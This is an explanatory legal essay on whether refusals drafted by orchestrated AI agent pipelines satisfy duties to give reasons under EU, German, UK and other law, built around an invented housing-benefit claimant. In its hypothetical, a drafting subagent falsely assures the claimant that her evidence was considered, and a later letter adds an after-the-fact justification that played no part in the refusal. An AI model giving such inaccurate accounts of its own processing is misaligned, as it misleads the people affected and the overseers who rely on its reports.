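# Can decisions made by orchestrated AI agents meet legal duties to give reasons?

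## What is an agent pipeline, and what is a duty to give reasons?

An agent pipeline is a system in which one AI program splits a task among several others and combines their outputs into one result. The program in charge, called the orchestrator, assigns the work and determines how the outputs are used. It is usually a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The other programs, called subagents, each handle one part of the task, such as reading evidence, finding the law or drafting a letter. Governments are already piloting such systems. *Deutschland kann KI*, a report by Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), covers 20 pilots that municipalities ran between March and May 2026, including one on housing benefit. Officials kept the final decision throughout.

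A duty to give reasons is a public body's legal obligation to tell the person affected by a decision why it was made. Most legal systems have some version of this duty (Slosser, 2022, *Thoughts on the Black Box*), though its source and reach vary by country. The duty developed around human officials, who read a file, decided and wrote down why. In an agent pipeline, different programs can do the reading, deciding and writing, and most of the legal difficulty comes from that separation.

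### Ms K's claim

Ms K, an invented claimant, rents a flat, works part-time and applies to her local authority for housing benefit. The scheme, also invented, is open to tenants whose income averaged no more than 1,800 a month over the last three months, excluding back pay for work done before those months. Her payslips show 1,650 for January, 1,650 for February and 2,250 for March. The March figure includes 600 of back pay for the previous autumn, and she encloses a letter from her employer confirming this. Her average without the back pay is 1,650, so she qualifies, but she would not if it were counted, because her average would then be 1,850.

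The authority's orchestrator receives the whole file and sends parts of it to five subagents in turn.

| Subagent's task | What it receives | What it hands back |
|---|---|---|
| Check completeness | The application form and all enclosures | A list: form, tenancy agreement, three payslips, employer's letter; nothing missing |
| Extract facts | The same documents | Rent, address and three monthly pay figures, with a remark that March includes 600 of back pay from the autumn |
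| Find the rules | A question: which income rules apply to this kind of claimant? | The limit of 1,800, the three-month average, the exception for back pay |
| Calculate income | The three pay figures and the rules | An average of 1,850, which is 50 over the limit |
| Draft the letter | The result, the rules and the list of documents | A refusal letter for signature |

The orchestrator received the remark about back pay but did not pass it on. It sent the calculating subagent the three figures without the remark, so the subagent had the exception but no fact to apply it to. Its arithmetic is correct. The draft letter is clear and polite. It gives Ms K's average income as 1,850 and the limit as 1,800, and refuses the claim. Her payslips and her employer's letter were on the list of documents, so the draft also assures her that the authority took them into account. An official reads the draft,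 checks that 1,850 is more than 1,800, and signs.

This kind of loss is a familiar weakness of the design. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for software developers, describes the orchestrator as an information bottleneck. When one subagent finds something that matters to another, the information has to pass through the orchestrator, and after several such handoffs "critical details are often lost or summarized away."

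Someone could still find out what happened to the remark if the authority kept the trace. A trace is the stored sequence of messages, tool calls (an agent's requests to other software, such as a database search) and outputs that a pipeline produces while it runs. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, calls a pipeline traceable when it has clear roles, structured handoffs and saved records that let people work out who did what at each step. In Ms K's trace, the remark appears in the second subagent's output but not in the fourth's input, though nobody may ever check. A trace does not necessarily qualify as an audit trail, which has to last, reveal any tampering and allow a reviewer to reconstruct the decision.

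### How this differs from older software and from a chatbot

Public authorities automated benefit decisions long before language models existed. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian federal agencies, gives the example of a traditional rules-based system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. People write every rule in such a program in advance. The same inputs give the same output, and the program can log which rule it applied to which fact. The Ombudsman wants the audit trail to come from the written rules and their interaction with the facts of the case.

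If Ms K's authority had used a program of this kind and its input form had lacked a field for back pay, the fault would have been serious and affected every claimant in her position, but anyone with access to the rules could have found it. Nobody at her authority wrote a rule telling the orchestrator to drop remarks. The model generated its instruction afresh for her case, and its instruction for the next claimant may be worded differently and leave out different things.

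The contrast has limits, because developers can fix the order of the steps and give the income calculation to an ordinary calculator. Anthropic recommends the orchestrator design for work whose sequence developers know beforehand. But a fixed order does not determine what text each model will produce, or how much of that text the orchestrator will pass on.

If the official had instead pasted the whole file into a single chatbot and asked for a decision, the payslips, the employer's letter and the rules would all have been in one context window, which is the text a model can use at one time. The chatbot might still have overlooked the letter, but the letter would have been available when it produced its answer. In the orchestrator design, each subagent works in its own context window and returns only its findings. The subagent that drafted Ms K's refusal never received any of her payslips,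 and the one that processed them never received the outcome. If the official now asks the drafting subagent why the authority refused Ms K, it can base its answer only on what the orchestrator supplied.

### What reasons are for

The Ombudsman Western Australia's *Giving reasons for decisions* (2009), a short guideline for state officials, starts from the point that every decision had at least one alternative. Reasons explain to the person affected why the authority chose this one. Their most practical use is to help that person decide whether to appeal. If the authority tells Ms K only that she does not meet the income criteria, she has to guess why. If it tells her that it averaged three payslips and counted the full 2,250 for March, she knows what to dispute and which document proves her point.

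Courts need reasons as well. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (Fink and Finck, 2022) describes the duty in EU law as enabling individuals to challenge decisions and courts to review them. In judicial review, a court examines whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one, and lawfulness often depends on how the authority reached the decision. Misreading the back-pay exception is a different kind of error from never noticing the back pay, but a judge who has only the bare refusal cannot tell which one the authority made.

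A duty to give reasons also gives officials a greater incentive to rest their decisions on acknowledged facts and to identify the issues carefully, according to the Ombudsman Western Australia, and their colleagues can use the reasons as guidance in later cases. A caseworker who has to write a sentence about the employer's letter must first work out what to make of it, and may change her mind while she writes. Writing reasons can improve a decision this way only while the outcome is still open. In Ms K's pipeline, a subagent drafts the decision letter last and nothing goes back to the earlier stages, so the letter could not have corrected the calculation however well the subagent wrote it. For the duty to influence the decision, a designer would have to add a step that returns doubtful cases to an earlier stage.

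The last purpose is respect for the person. A refusal without explanation gives Ms K nothing to answer. By giving reasons, the authority treats her as someone who can follow an argument and reply to it, and lets her see how far it understood what she put forward. Slosser points out that a standard explanation may satisfy people when they believe it comes from a human, but not when a machine has produced it, even if the wording is identical. He regards this as a behavioural obstacle and not a legal issue as such. That seems too quick if the duty exists partly to protect respect for the person, although it is hard to say how a court would measure respect.

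### What does not count as reasons

Reasons concern one decision about one person. Authorities publish or keep several other things that resemble them, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman treats these separately.

The authority might describe the system on its website, saying that it uses a language model with five subagents, that it tests them every month and that officials approve every letter. This may be true and useful to the public, but it would not help Ms K, because it would read the same if she had won. A notice that the authority used AI would help her even less, because it would alert her to the possibility of a certain kind of mistake without showing whether one occurred.

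The file comes closer, since it holds her payslips and her employer's letter, and also the missing remark if the authority adds the trace. A patient reader could work out what happened from it. But the file does not show which material mattered to the decision, and the duty requires the authority to explain that. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says a printout of the outcome is not a sufficient statement of reasons, but the statement need not include every detail of how the decision was reached. Complex calculations can be left out of the letter if they are in the audit trail and the person can get them on request.

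Slosser argues that the reasons for a decision should include very little about the inner workings of the system that made it. The law requires a caseworker to give the legal basis of a decision in a form that the applicant can use to reapply or appeal. It has never required her to describe the architecture of her brain or report which thoughts weighed most, and Slosser would hold AI systems to the same standard. This is persuasive as far as the mathematics of a model is concerned, because Ms K could do nothing with a list of numerical weights.

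However, the comparison with a brain fits a single model better than a pipeline. An orchestrator and its subagents exchange messages in ordinary language, which are more like memos between colleagues than neurons firing. If a human team had refused Ms K because a memo left out the back pay, we would explain the refusal by the omission in the memo, not by the team's neurology.

The human standard is also somewhat unclear. In Slosser's simplified example, a letter refusing a social benefit would usually contain standard text setting out the rules, a rather vague statement that the applicant's information did not fit the criteria, and instructions for reapplying or appealing. He concedes that setting the bar at current practice could entrench institutions' reluctance to go into detail. He limits his proposal to routine decisions that officials make on paper and by comparison with past cases.

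That letter contains less than official guidance recommends. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a statement of reasons typically sets out the decision, the findings on the material facts and an assessment of the evidence. It also explains why the authority preferred this outcome to the alternatives, shows that the authority had the power to decide and applied the right legal test, and lists the ways to challenge the result. The Ombudsman Western Australia also recommends that officials include the date and the decision-maker's name, and record whether they accepted or rejected the evidence on key facts. It expects them to address the substantial issues on which the decision depends, which in Ms K's case means the back pay, but not every point an applicant raises.

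### Three tests

A refusal letter from a pipeline has to pass three tests, and it can pass one while failing another.

Reasons are adequate if they cover the points that mattered in enough detail for the person to understand the decision and judge whether to challenge it. Ms K's letter gives the average and the limit, which is more than many refusals contain, but it gives no information about the back pay, which decides her case.

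A reason is genuine if the decision-maker actually relied on it at the time, rather than composing it to justify the decision. Philosophers draw a related distinction between the reasons that motivate an act and the reasons that would justify it. The comparison of 1,850 with 1,800 is a genuine reason because it produced the refusal. The assurance about the employer's letter is not genuine. One subagent extracted a fact from the letter, but the calculation never used it, and the draft included the assurance only because the letter was on a list.

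A decision is attributable if the law can treat it as made by a person or body with the power to make it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to design their systems so that they can show who made a decision, under what authority and how. Ms K's refusal carries an official's name, but counting the 600 settled her case. No official chose to count it, and the official who signed the refusal did not know there was a choice to make.

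Changing a letter to meet one test can make it do worse on another. Suppose Ms K complains, and the authority asks the drafting subagent for a fuller letter. The new letter says that the authority considered the back pay and counted it because the employer's letter did not show clearly enough when she had done the work. This does better on adequacy because it gives Ms K a point she can contest. But nobody had doubted the employer's letter when the authority refused her claim, and the subagent added that ground afterwards.

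## What does EU law require when a decision is automated?

If Ms K lives in an EU member state, administrative law entitles her to reasons from the authority that refused her, however it prepared the refusal. Data protection law adds further rights, but the strongest apply only to solely automated decisions, in which no human takes a meaningful part. An official signed her refusal after checking that 1,850 is more than 1,800, and it is not obvious whether that makes the decision solely automated.

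### The duty to give reasons

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's institutions to state reasons for their legal acts. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a right to good administration, which under paragraph 2(c) includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions." Neither article mentions automation, so an EU agency that uses an agent pipeline has the same duty to give reasons as one that does not.

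The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) requires such reasons to show clearly and unequivocally the reasoning the institution followed, so that the person affected can learn why it acted and the Court can review what it did. The detail required depends on the kind of decision and its context, and the institution does not have to discuss every fact and point of law.

An authority that relies on AI can fail to meet even this fairly modest standard. In *The Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (2026), Zußner and Wang and experts on other legal systems each explain how their own law would treat an invented case. Ms Tramp wants a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk, but an AI program advises against it. The local authority follows the advice, tells her only that a licence "would be contrary to the public interest", and will not let her see the program.

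Leonardo Parona, who addresses the question under EU law, expects that the CJEU would annul such a refusal if it came from an EU body. A bare reference to an AI system's unintelligible opinion does not give Ms Tramp enough information to judge whether the refusal is lawful. He also doubts that the authority could fix this by giving reasons after she had sued, because she needed them to decide whether to sue.

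Ms K's letter contains more than Ms Tramp's, but the back pay decides Ms K's case, so an authority would have only a weak argument for leaving out what makes up the 1,850.

Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies. When national authorities apply EU law, its general principles and the right to an effective remedy impose a comparable duty to give reasons. In *Heylens* (1987), an early CJEU ruling on this duty, a French minister had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma, citing only the unfavourable opinion of a committee that gave no reasons. The Court held that the trainer had to be able to find out the reasons, because otherwise he could not properly defend his right to work in France. He would have been in the same position if the unexplained opinion had come from a language model.

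Ms K's housing benefit comes from a national scheme, so her right to reasons would come mainly from national law. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, covers both reasons and automation. Section 39 requires an authority to give the main factual and legal grounds for its decision and the considerations behind any use of discretion. It exempts decisions issued with automatic equipment, but only if the circumstances do not call for reasons. Section 35a allows an authority to automate a decision completely only if legislation permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (room for judgement in applying an open-ended legal term).

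Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, who answer for Germany in Zußner and Wang's study, conclude that section 35a by itself makes Ms Tramp's refusal unlawful. The program weighed factors, which the act reserves for people, and the authority cannot correct that error afterwards. They treat the refusal as fully automated, whereas Parona describes a human decision-maker who relied heavily on an AI system. Since specialists classified the same short story differently, courts may well disagree about Ms K too.

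Her scheme appears to leave no discretion because its limit and exception are both fixed. A rule like section 35a would therefore let her authority automate the decision if legislation permitted it. Actual housing benefit claims in Germany fall under a separate procedural code for social benefits.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A public authority will usually need to rely on authorisation by law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed redrafting the article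 as a list of situations in which such decisions are allowed, which still includes authorisation by law.

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The reach of both articles therefore depends on what counts as a decision. A leading ruling on this is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case.

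SCHUFA calculates scores that predict, for example, how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

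The CJEU rejected this division of roles and read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a solely automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not use Article 15(1)(h) against SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score. She could ask the bank, but banks generally do not have that information. Companies could also get around Article 22 by describing the automated step as preparatory and leaving the last step to someone else.

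### Could the income figure be the decision about Ms K?

Ms K's case closely resembles OQ's. The income subagent's figure led directly to a refusal under the scheme's rules, and the official only compared two numbers. Like OQ's lender, the official had a figure but did not know how it had been produced.

SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas a single authority runs Ms K's pipeline and signs her letter. Her authority cannot tell her that someone else holds the information, so the gap in protection is smaller, but it remains. If the official's approval is the only decision, the decision is not solely automated, so an authority could avoid Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) by adding a signature. Ms K would then lose the protection of both articles even though no human considered the point that settled her case.

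A court would also consider how the authority's officials behave in practice. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the SCHUFA score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what banks did with it. For Ms K, the comparable facts would include how often officials change the pipeline's result, whether they open the payslips and how much time they have for each file. If they regularly recalculated incomes and corrected some of them, the pipeline's figure would look more like advice.

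A pipeline raises a further difficulty that a single credit score does not. Ms K lost her benefit because of the orchestrator's omission, not the income subagent's arithmetic. If a court treated the income figure as the decision, the authority could truthfully explain that the system had averaged three monthly payments, without revealing the omission.

It makes more sense to treat the whole proposed refusal as the decision, because the official relied on it and it resulted from every step that shaped the figure. SCHUFA supports this reading but does not settle it, since the Court considered only one score from one company.

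If the proposed refusal counts as a solely automated decision, Ms K gains both a right to an explanation and the protection of Article 22. The CJEU reads that article as a general prohibition on such decisions, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. Her authority would need a law that authorises such decisions and at least allows her to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and challenge the outcome. Without such a law, the refusal would breach the GDPR even if the income figure had been right.

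### Explaining the procedure actually applied

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked about the logic, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

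An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given CK enough information to understand how it calculated the score. The agency provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again.

Vienna's administrative court asked an expert what CK would need at a minimum. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

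The CJEU required an explanation that is useful to the person. CK had a right to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it had used them. The complexity of the processing did not remove the duty to explain. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

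The phrase "actually applied" mattered for CK because the Austrian court saw clear signs that the information she had received was false. The score she was given indicated good credit, but the agency had told the phone company the opposite. The CJEU held that if two different results existed, the agency had to explain how it had reached the one that led to the refusal. Even a clear explanation of a different calculation would not satisfy Article 15(1)(h).

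The method the Court suggested would help Ms K. Her authority could tell her that without the 600 of back pay her average would have been 1,650 and she would have qualified, which would expose the mistake. But the authority would have to know which change to test. Someone unaware of the missing remark might tell her that she would have qualified if she had earned 150 less over the three months, which is true but would not lead her to the back pay.

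Other responses would fail the Court's test. A printout of the trace would describe every step, but it would be too long for most claimants to follow. The fuller letter that the drafting subagent wrote after her complaint would be easy to follow, but it included a doubt about the employer's letter that had played no part in the refusal, so it would not describe the procedure the authority applied.

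Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and an Austrian statute generally denied people access to information if disclosure would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion. An organisation that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A public authority that buys its pipeline could face a similar dispute over the instructions the supplier wrote for the models.

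This right does not replace the duty to give reasons. Ms K would have to ask for the information, whereas an authority must normally include its reasons with the decision. The Court's ruling also concerned automated decisions within Article 22, so she would first have to win her argument from SCHUFA. People affected by decisions of the EU's own institutions have an equivalent right under a separate regulation, as Parona notes in Zußner and Wang's study.

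### Self-learning systems and the right to a remedy

The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned an EU directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. National passenger information units compare these records with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning AI systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

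It also objected, independently of the directive's wording, that the opacity of AI technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a particular passenger. Staff could not then review the match properly, and the passenger might lose the effective judicial remedy that Article 47 of the Charter guarantees.

The Court set out several safeguards for the systems that the directive allows. Staff must review every match individually, without automated means and by clear and objective criteria, and the units must document all processing, including this review. Authorities must take the human review into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the automated result. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court, although the authority may withhold the criteria during the administrative procedure.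 If they sue, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work, and so must the passengers, except where state security is under threat.

The pipeline in Ms K's case would probably not count as self-learning in this sense. Its models normally change only when a developer retrains or replaces them, and the income limit comes from the scheme. But the orchestrator writes new instructions for each case, and it can affect which facts influence the decision even if nobody has changed a criterion.

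The CJEU's concern about remedies is more relevant to her. Even if nobody can find out why the orchestrator left out the remark, a trace would show a judge that it did, which might be enough to overturn the refusal. The CJEU was worried about matches that nobody could explain, and it said only that the technology "may" deprive people of a remedy. For a pipeline, much would depend on how much of the case a court could reconstruct from the authority's records.

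### What national courts have demanded

Several national courts have ruled on software that public authorities use. In 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, decided cases about a program that assigned teachers to schools. According to Stefano D'Ancona, who reports on Italy in Zußner and Wang's study, the court accepted automation but required the rule behind the program to be understandable and accessible. People must be able to check which priorities and data determined the outcome. The court gave no weight to suppliers' confidentiality, reasoning that a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. A regional court in Lazio had already held in 2017 that source code is an administrative document and that a description of the algorithm is no substitute for it.

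Dutch courts have concentrated on the data behind a calculation. AERIUS is a program that calculates nitrogen deposition for environmental permits. According to the same study by Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink, the Dutch Council of State ruled in 2017 that authorities must fully, promptly and on their own initiative disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind decisions that rely on AERIUS. In 2018 the Council clarified that this duty applies above all to the data an authority enters for the particular case. Authorities have to supply standard data, such as a complete dataset, only to someone who requests them and needs them for an appeal.

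This rule would help Ms K considerably. The data in her case were three monthly pay figures and an unstated assumption that all of her March pay counted. If the letter had set these out, she could have seen the mistake at once. But the rule was developed for data that officials enter themselves, and in her case the orchestrator selected what each subagent received. For the rule to have the same effect here, courts would have to treat each handoff as an entry of data and require authorities to disclose the handoffs that mattered.

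A lack of transparency can also make the use of a whole system unlawful. Verboeket and van den Brink cite a 2020 judgment by a district court in The Hague about SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to combine personal data and find people at higher risk of committing welfare fraud.

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency foundation, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for discounted electricity. Code can reveal a lot about a rules-based program like this. The code of an agent pipeline would show the order of the steps and perhaps the orchestrator's standing instructions, but not what the orchestrator left out of Ms K's case.

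The Austrian position therefore suits pipelines better. Matthias Zußner considers the authority's refusal in Ms Tramp's case unlawful because it lacks sufficient reasons. He thinks she needs a clear understanding of the factors behind the refusal, but not the source code. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer reach a similar conclusion for Germany. If the law allowed full automation there, the authority would have to explain the logic and determining factors of the individual decision, and code that only experts can read would be unlikely to do this. If the algorithm was too opaque for the authority to give reasons, the court would forbid the authority to use it when deciding again.

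Zußner and Wang's experts also disagree about whether an authority can supply its reasons late:

| Legal system | Does Ms Tramp get the source code? | Can the authority give its reasons during the court case? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | No, unless it is in the case file | It can present new reasons, but they do not cure the original lack of reasons; the court decides the application itself |
| EU institutions | Possibly access to the program, or at least an explanation of its structure and logic | Probably not |
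| Germany | Probably neither necessary nor sufficient | Yes, but only the considerations that actually led to the decision |
| Italy | Yes, if she needs it to defend a direct interest | Yes, but the court can still annul the decision, especially if the new reasons differ from the original ones |
| Netherlands | Not necessarily; she must ask in time and show that she needs it for her appeal | Yes; the court can overlook the defect if it probably did not disadvantage her |

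An Estonian case comes closest to what went wrong for Ms K. People had complained that an automated system processed forest notifications under a simplified procedure when the full one should have applied. In December 2022 Tallinn Administrative Court found that the system could not exercise discretion. It only checked whether a notification complied with the rules and referred problematic cases to an official. The court recognised that such a system might miss a case that needed the full procedure. This had not happened in the cases before it, but Katrin Nyman-Metcalf reports that proof of such a failure would have been a ground for ruling for the complainant. Ms K could argue that her authority's pipeline failed similarly, because it had evidence of back pay and did not bring it to the official's attention.

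### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of a decision, even if the decision was not fully automated. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and it applies when a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant impact, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

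Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so a housing benefit pipeline would very likely qualify. Parona doubts that Article 86 would help Ms Tramp, because Annex III does not seem to include a program that advises on kiosk licences.

A supplier might try to avoid the high-risk category by claiming an exemption for systems that carry out only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Considered alone, each of the five subagents in Ms K's case could fit that description. The exemption would be much harder to claim for the whole pipeline, because it proposes the outcome.

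Under Article 86, Ms K would not have to show that the pipeline had decided her case, which is the main obstacle for her in data protection law. The article covers decisions that an authority takes using AI output. The authority would also have to explain that AI programs selected the facts, calculated her income and drafted the refusal, which traditional reasons can leave out.

French law already provides something similar. According to Maximilien Lanna, who covers France in Zußner and Wang's study, an authority must state in an individual decision that it used an algorithm. On request, it must explain how and to what extent the algorithm contributed, what data it used, where the data came from, which parameters it applied and, where applicable, how it weighted them in that person's case. This is more specific than Article 86, which leaves open what the "main elements" of a decision are.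 Ms K would say that the back pay was one of them, but the authority might reply that nobody had considered it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

It is hard to say when Ms K could first rely on Article 86. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of suppliers and deployers, including those on logging and human oversight. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not amend it. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the general date has not moved except for provisions with their own dates. Read literally,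 then, Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

The authority could object that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and that the rules on which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Ms K could answer that the article refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Her reading fits the text of the postponement better, but it would give people a right to explanations from authorities that do not yet have to keep the records needed to provide them.

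The European Union's amended Act has a transitional rule for high-risk systems already in service when the postponed sections begin to apply. Operators of these systems come under the Act only if the design later changes significantly, but suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rule's broad wording suggests that it extends to Article 86. If it does, an authority that introduced its pipeline in 2026 and made no significant changes to the design might not owe Ms K this explanation until 2030.

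## What does UK law require when a decision is automated?

Ms K starts from a weaker position in the UK than in the EU because UK public authorities have no general duty under common law (law developed by judges) to explain their decisions. She has to find legislation that requires reasons for this kind of decision, or persuade a court that fairness requires them. Since February 2026, data protection law has also given some people a right to information about automated decisions, but this is not the same as a right to reasons.

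### When fairness requires reasons

In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a planning case, the UK Supreme Court found that statutory duties to give reasons in planning law had developed piecemeal. It held that the common law should fill the gaps only where there are particularly strong grounds. Many benefit schemes provide for reasons and for an appeal to a tribunal that can decide the claim afresh, and a claimant normally has to appeal before seeking judicial review. Ms K's scheme, which is hypothetical, provides neither reasons nor an appeal, so she depends on the common law.

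The best precedent for someone seeking reasons is *Doody*, decided in 1993 by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The Home Secretary set the minimum period that prisoners with mandatory life sentences had to serve before they could be considered for release, and could depart from the trial judge's recommendation. Lord Mustill reasoned that a prisoner who knew only the facts of his offence and the length of his period had "virtually no means of ascertaining" whether the process had gone wrong. Because a court could correct certain errors, the prisoner needed an effective way to detect them. *Reasons*, a set of notes for law students from Oxford University Press, records that the House of Lords quashed the Home Secretary's decisions.

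A court might find that fairness demands less for Ms K's rent subsidy than for a prisoner's years in custody, because less is at stake. But Lord Mustill's argument fits her case well, because the authority made its mistake at a step she could not see. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) recalls that *Doody* required the Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working". The official who signed Ms K's refusal could show only a comparison of two numbers.

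The facts of *Dover* are closer to an agent pipeline than they first appear. In 2013 a council committee approved 521 homes in a protected landscape, although its planning officers had recommended a limit of 365. The council admitted breaching a statutory duty to publish its main reasons, and disputed only the remedy. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission, and the Supreme Court upheld that order. The Supreme Court added, without needing to decide the point, that the common law would also have required reasons. The scheme was controversial and departed from important policies, and nobody could infer the committee's reasons from the officers' report because the committee had rejected their advice.

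When a committee follows its officers' advice, courts normally infer that it adopted their reasoning, and it may not have to write anything more. An authority could make the same argument about an official who signs a pipeline's proposal. But the inference depends on the report containing the reasoning. The Dover officers had summarised the arguments on both sides, whereas the draft that reached Ms K's official did not mention back pay, so the official had no reasoning on that point to adopt.

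Dover's council also tried to rely on the minutes for its reasons, but they recorded only the views of three members who supported the scheme. The Court could not assume that the majority shared those views, and the council owed the public the reasoning of the committee as a whole. A lawyer who searched Ms K's trace for a sentence to present as the authority's reason would have a similar problem, because each subagent's output covers only its own task. A trace does have one advantage over minutes, because it shows what each program received.

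### Is Ms K's letter adequate?

When a decision-maker has a duty to give reasons, courts apply the standard Lord Brown set out in *South Bucks v Porter (No 2)* (2004). Mrs Porter had lived for years in a mobile home on her own land without planning permission. According to a case report in the trade magazine *Building*, the Court of Appeal considered a planning inspector's reasons for granting her permission insufficient, but the House of Lords ruled in her favour.

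Lord Brown held that reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must enable the reader to understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and need not deal with every relevant point. They must not create substantial doubt about whether the authority made an error of law or reached an irrational decision, though courts are slow to infer such errors. A challenger must also show that the inadequate reasons caused her substantial prejudice.

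Ms K's entitlement depended on her back pay, and she had enclosed her employer's letter to prove it. The authority might object that back pay was not a controversial issue when it refused her, because nobody had disagreed about it, but that objection is weak. She cannot tell from the refusal letter whether the authority misread the exception, rejected her evidence or overlooked it, so her doubt about why she lost is genuine rather than manufactured by a lawyer.

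The authority has a better argument on prejudice. Her three payslips add up to 5,550, and a third of that is 1,850, so she could work out that the authority had counted her March pay in full and would then have enough to contest the result. But she still would not know why the authority had done this, which Lord Brown's standard also covers, and many claimants would not think to check the sum. The letter probably fails the *Porter* test, but a court could reasonably disagree.

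Automating a decision should not change the standard of reasons required. In *Dover*, the Supreme Court said that what a duty to give reasons requires should not in principle depend on the procedure behind the decision. It was answering the council side's argument that local authorities owe less detailed explanations than planning inspectors, whose procedure is closer to a trial. On that approach, Ms K's authority must meet the same standard whether or not a pipeline prepared the refusal.

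### Can the authority improve its reasons later?

Courts sometimes reluctantly accept reasons given after a decision. The leading case is *Ermakov*, a Court of Appeal ruling reported in 1996. Westminster City Council had refused to house a homeless applicant and had a duty to tell him why. When he sued, a housing officer gave the court a different reason from the one in the council's letter. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on it, because an authority may not replace its original reasons with new ones. It may submit evidence that clarifies them, and in exceptional cases it may correct or add to them, for example where a typist left out some words.

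In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), a case about a student's assessment, Mr Justice Stanley Burnton listed what courts should consider when an authority gives reasons after its decision. If legislation requires the authority to give reasons with the decision, a court will accept later ones only in exceptional circumstances, if at all. In other cases, the court considers whether the new reasons are consistent with the old, whether they were clearly the original reasons of the whole decision-making body, whether there is a real risk that someone composed them afterwards to support the outcome, and how long the authority delayed before giving them. It treats reasons "especially carefully" if they first appear after a claimant has gone to court, and is more tolerant of those offered in correspondence while both sides are still trying to clarify the decision.

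Judges are cautious about reasons given after a decision is challenged, even when they do not suspect dishonesty. Sales explains that an official acting in good faith may still rationalise the decision in a way that answers the challenge.

The authority sent Ms K the drafting subagent's letter with the refusal, so the letter was not late in this sense, even though the outcome was already fixed when the subagent wrote it. Caseworkers also tend to write their letters after deciding, and courts accept this because the writer usually took part in the decision and can report it. The drafting subagent took no part in calculating Ms K's income, but the rule on late reasons would not cover this, because it concerns when an authority gives its reasons. Ms K would instead have to argue that the assurance about her employer's letter was never true.

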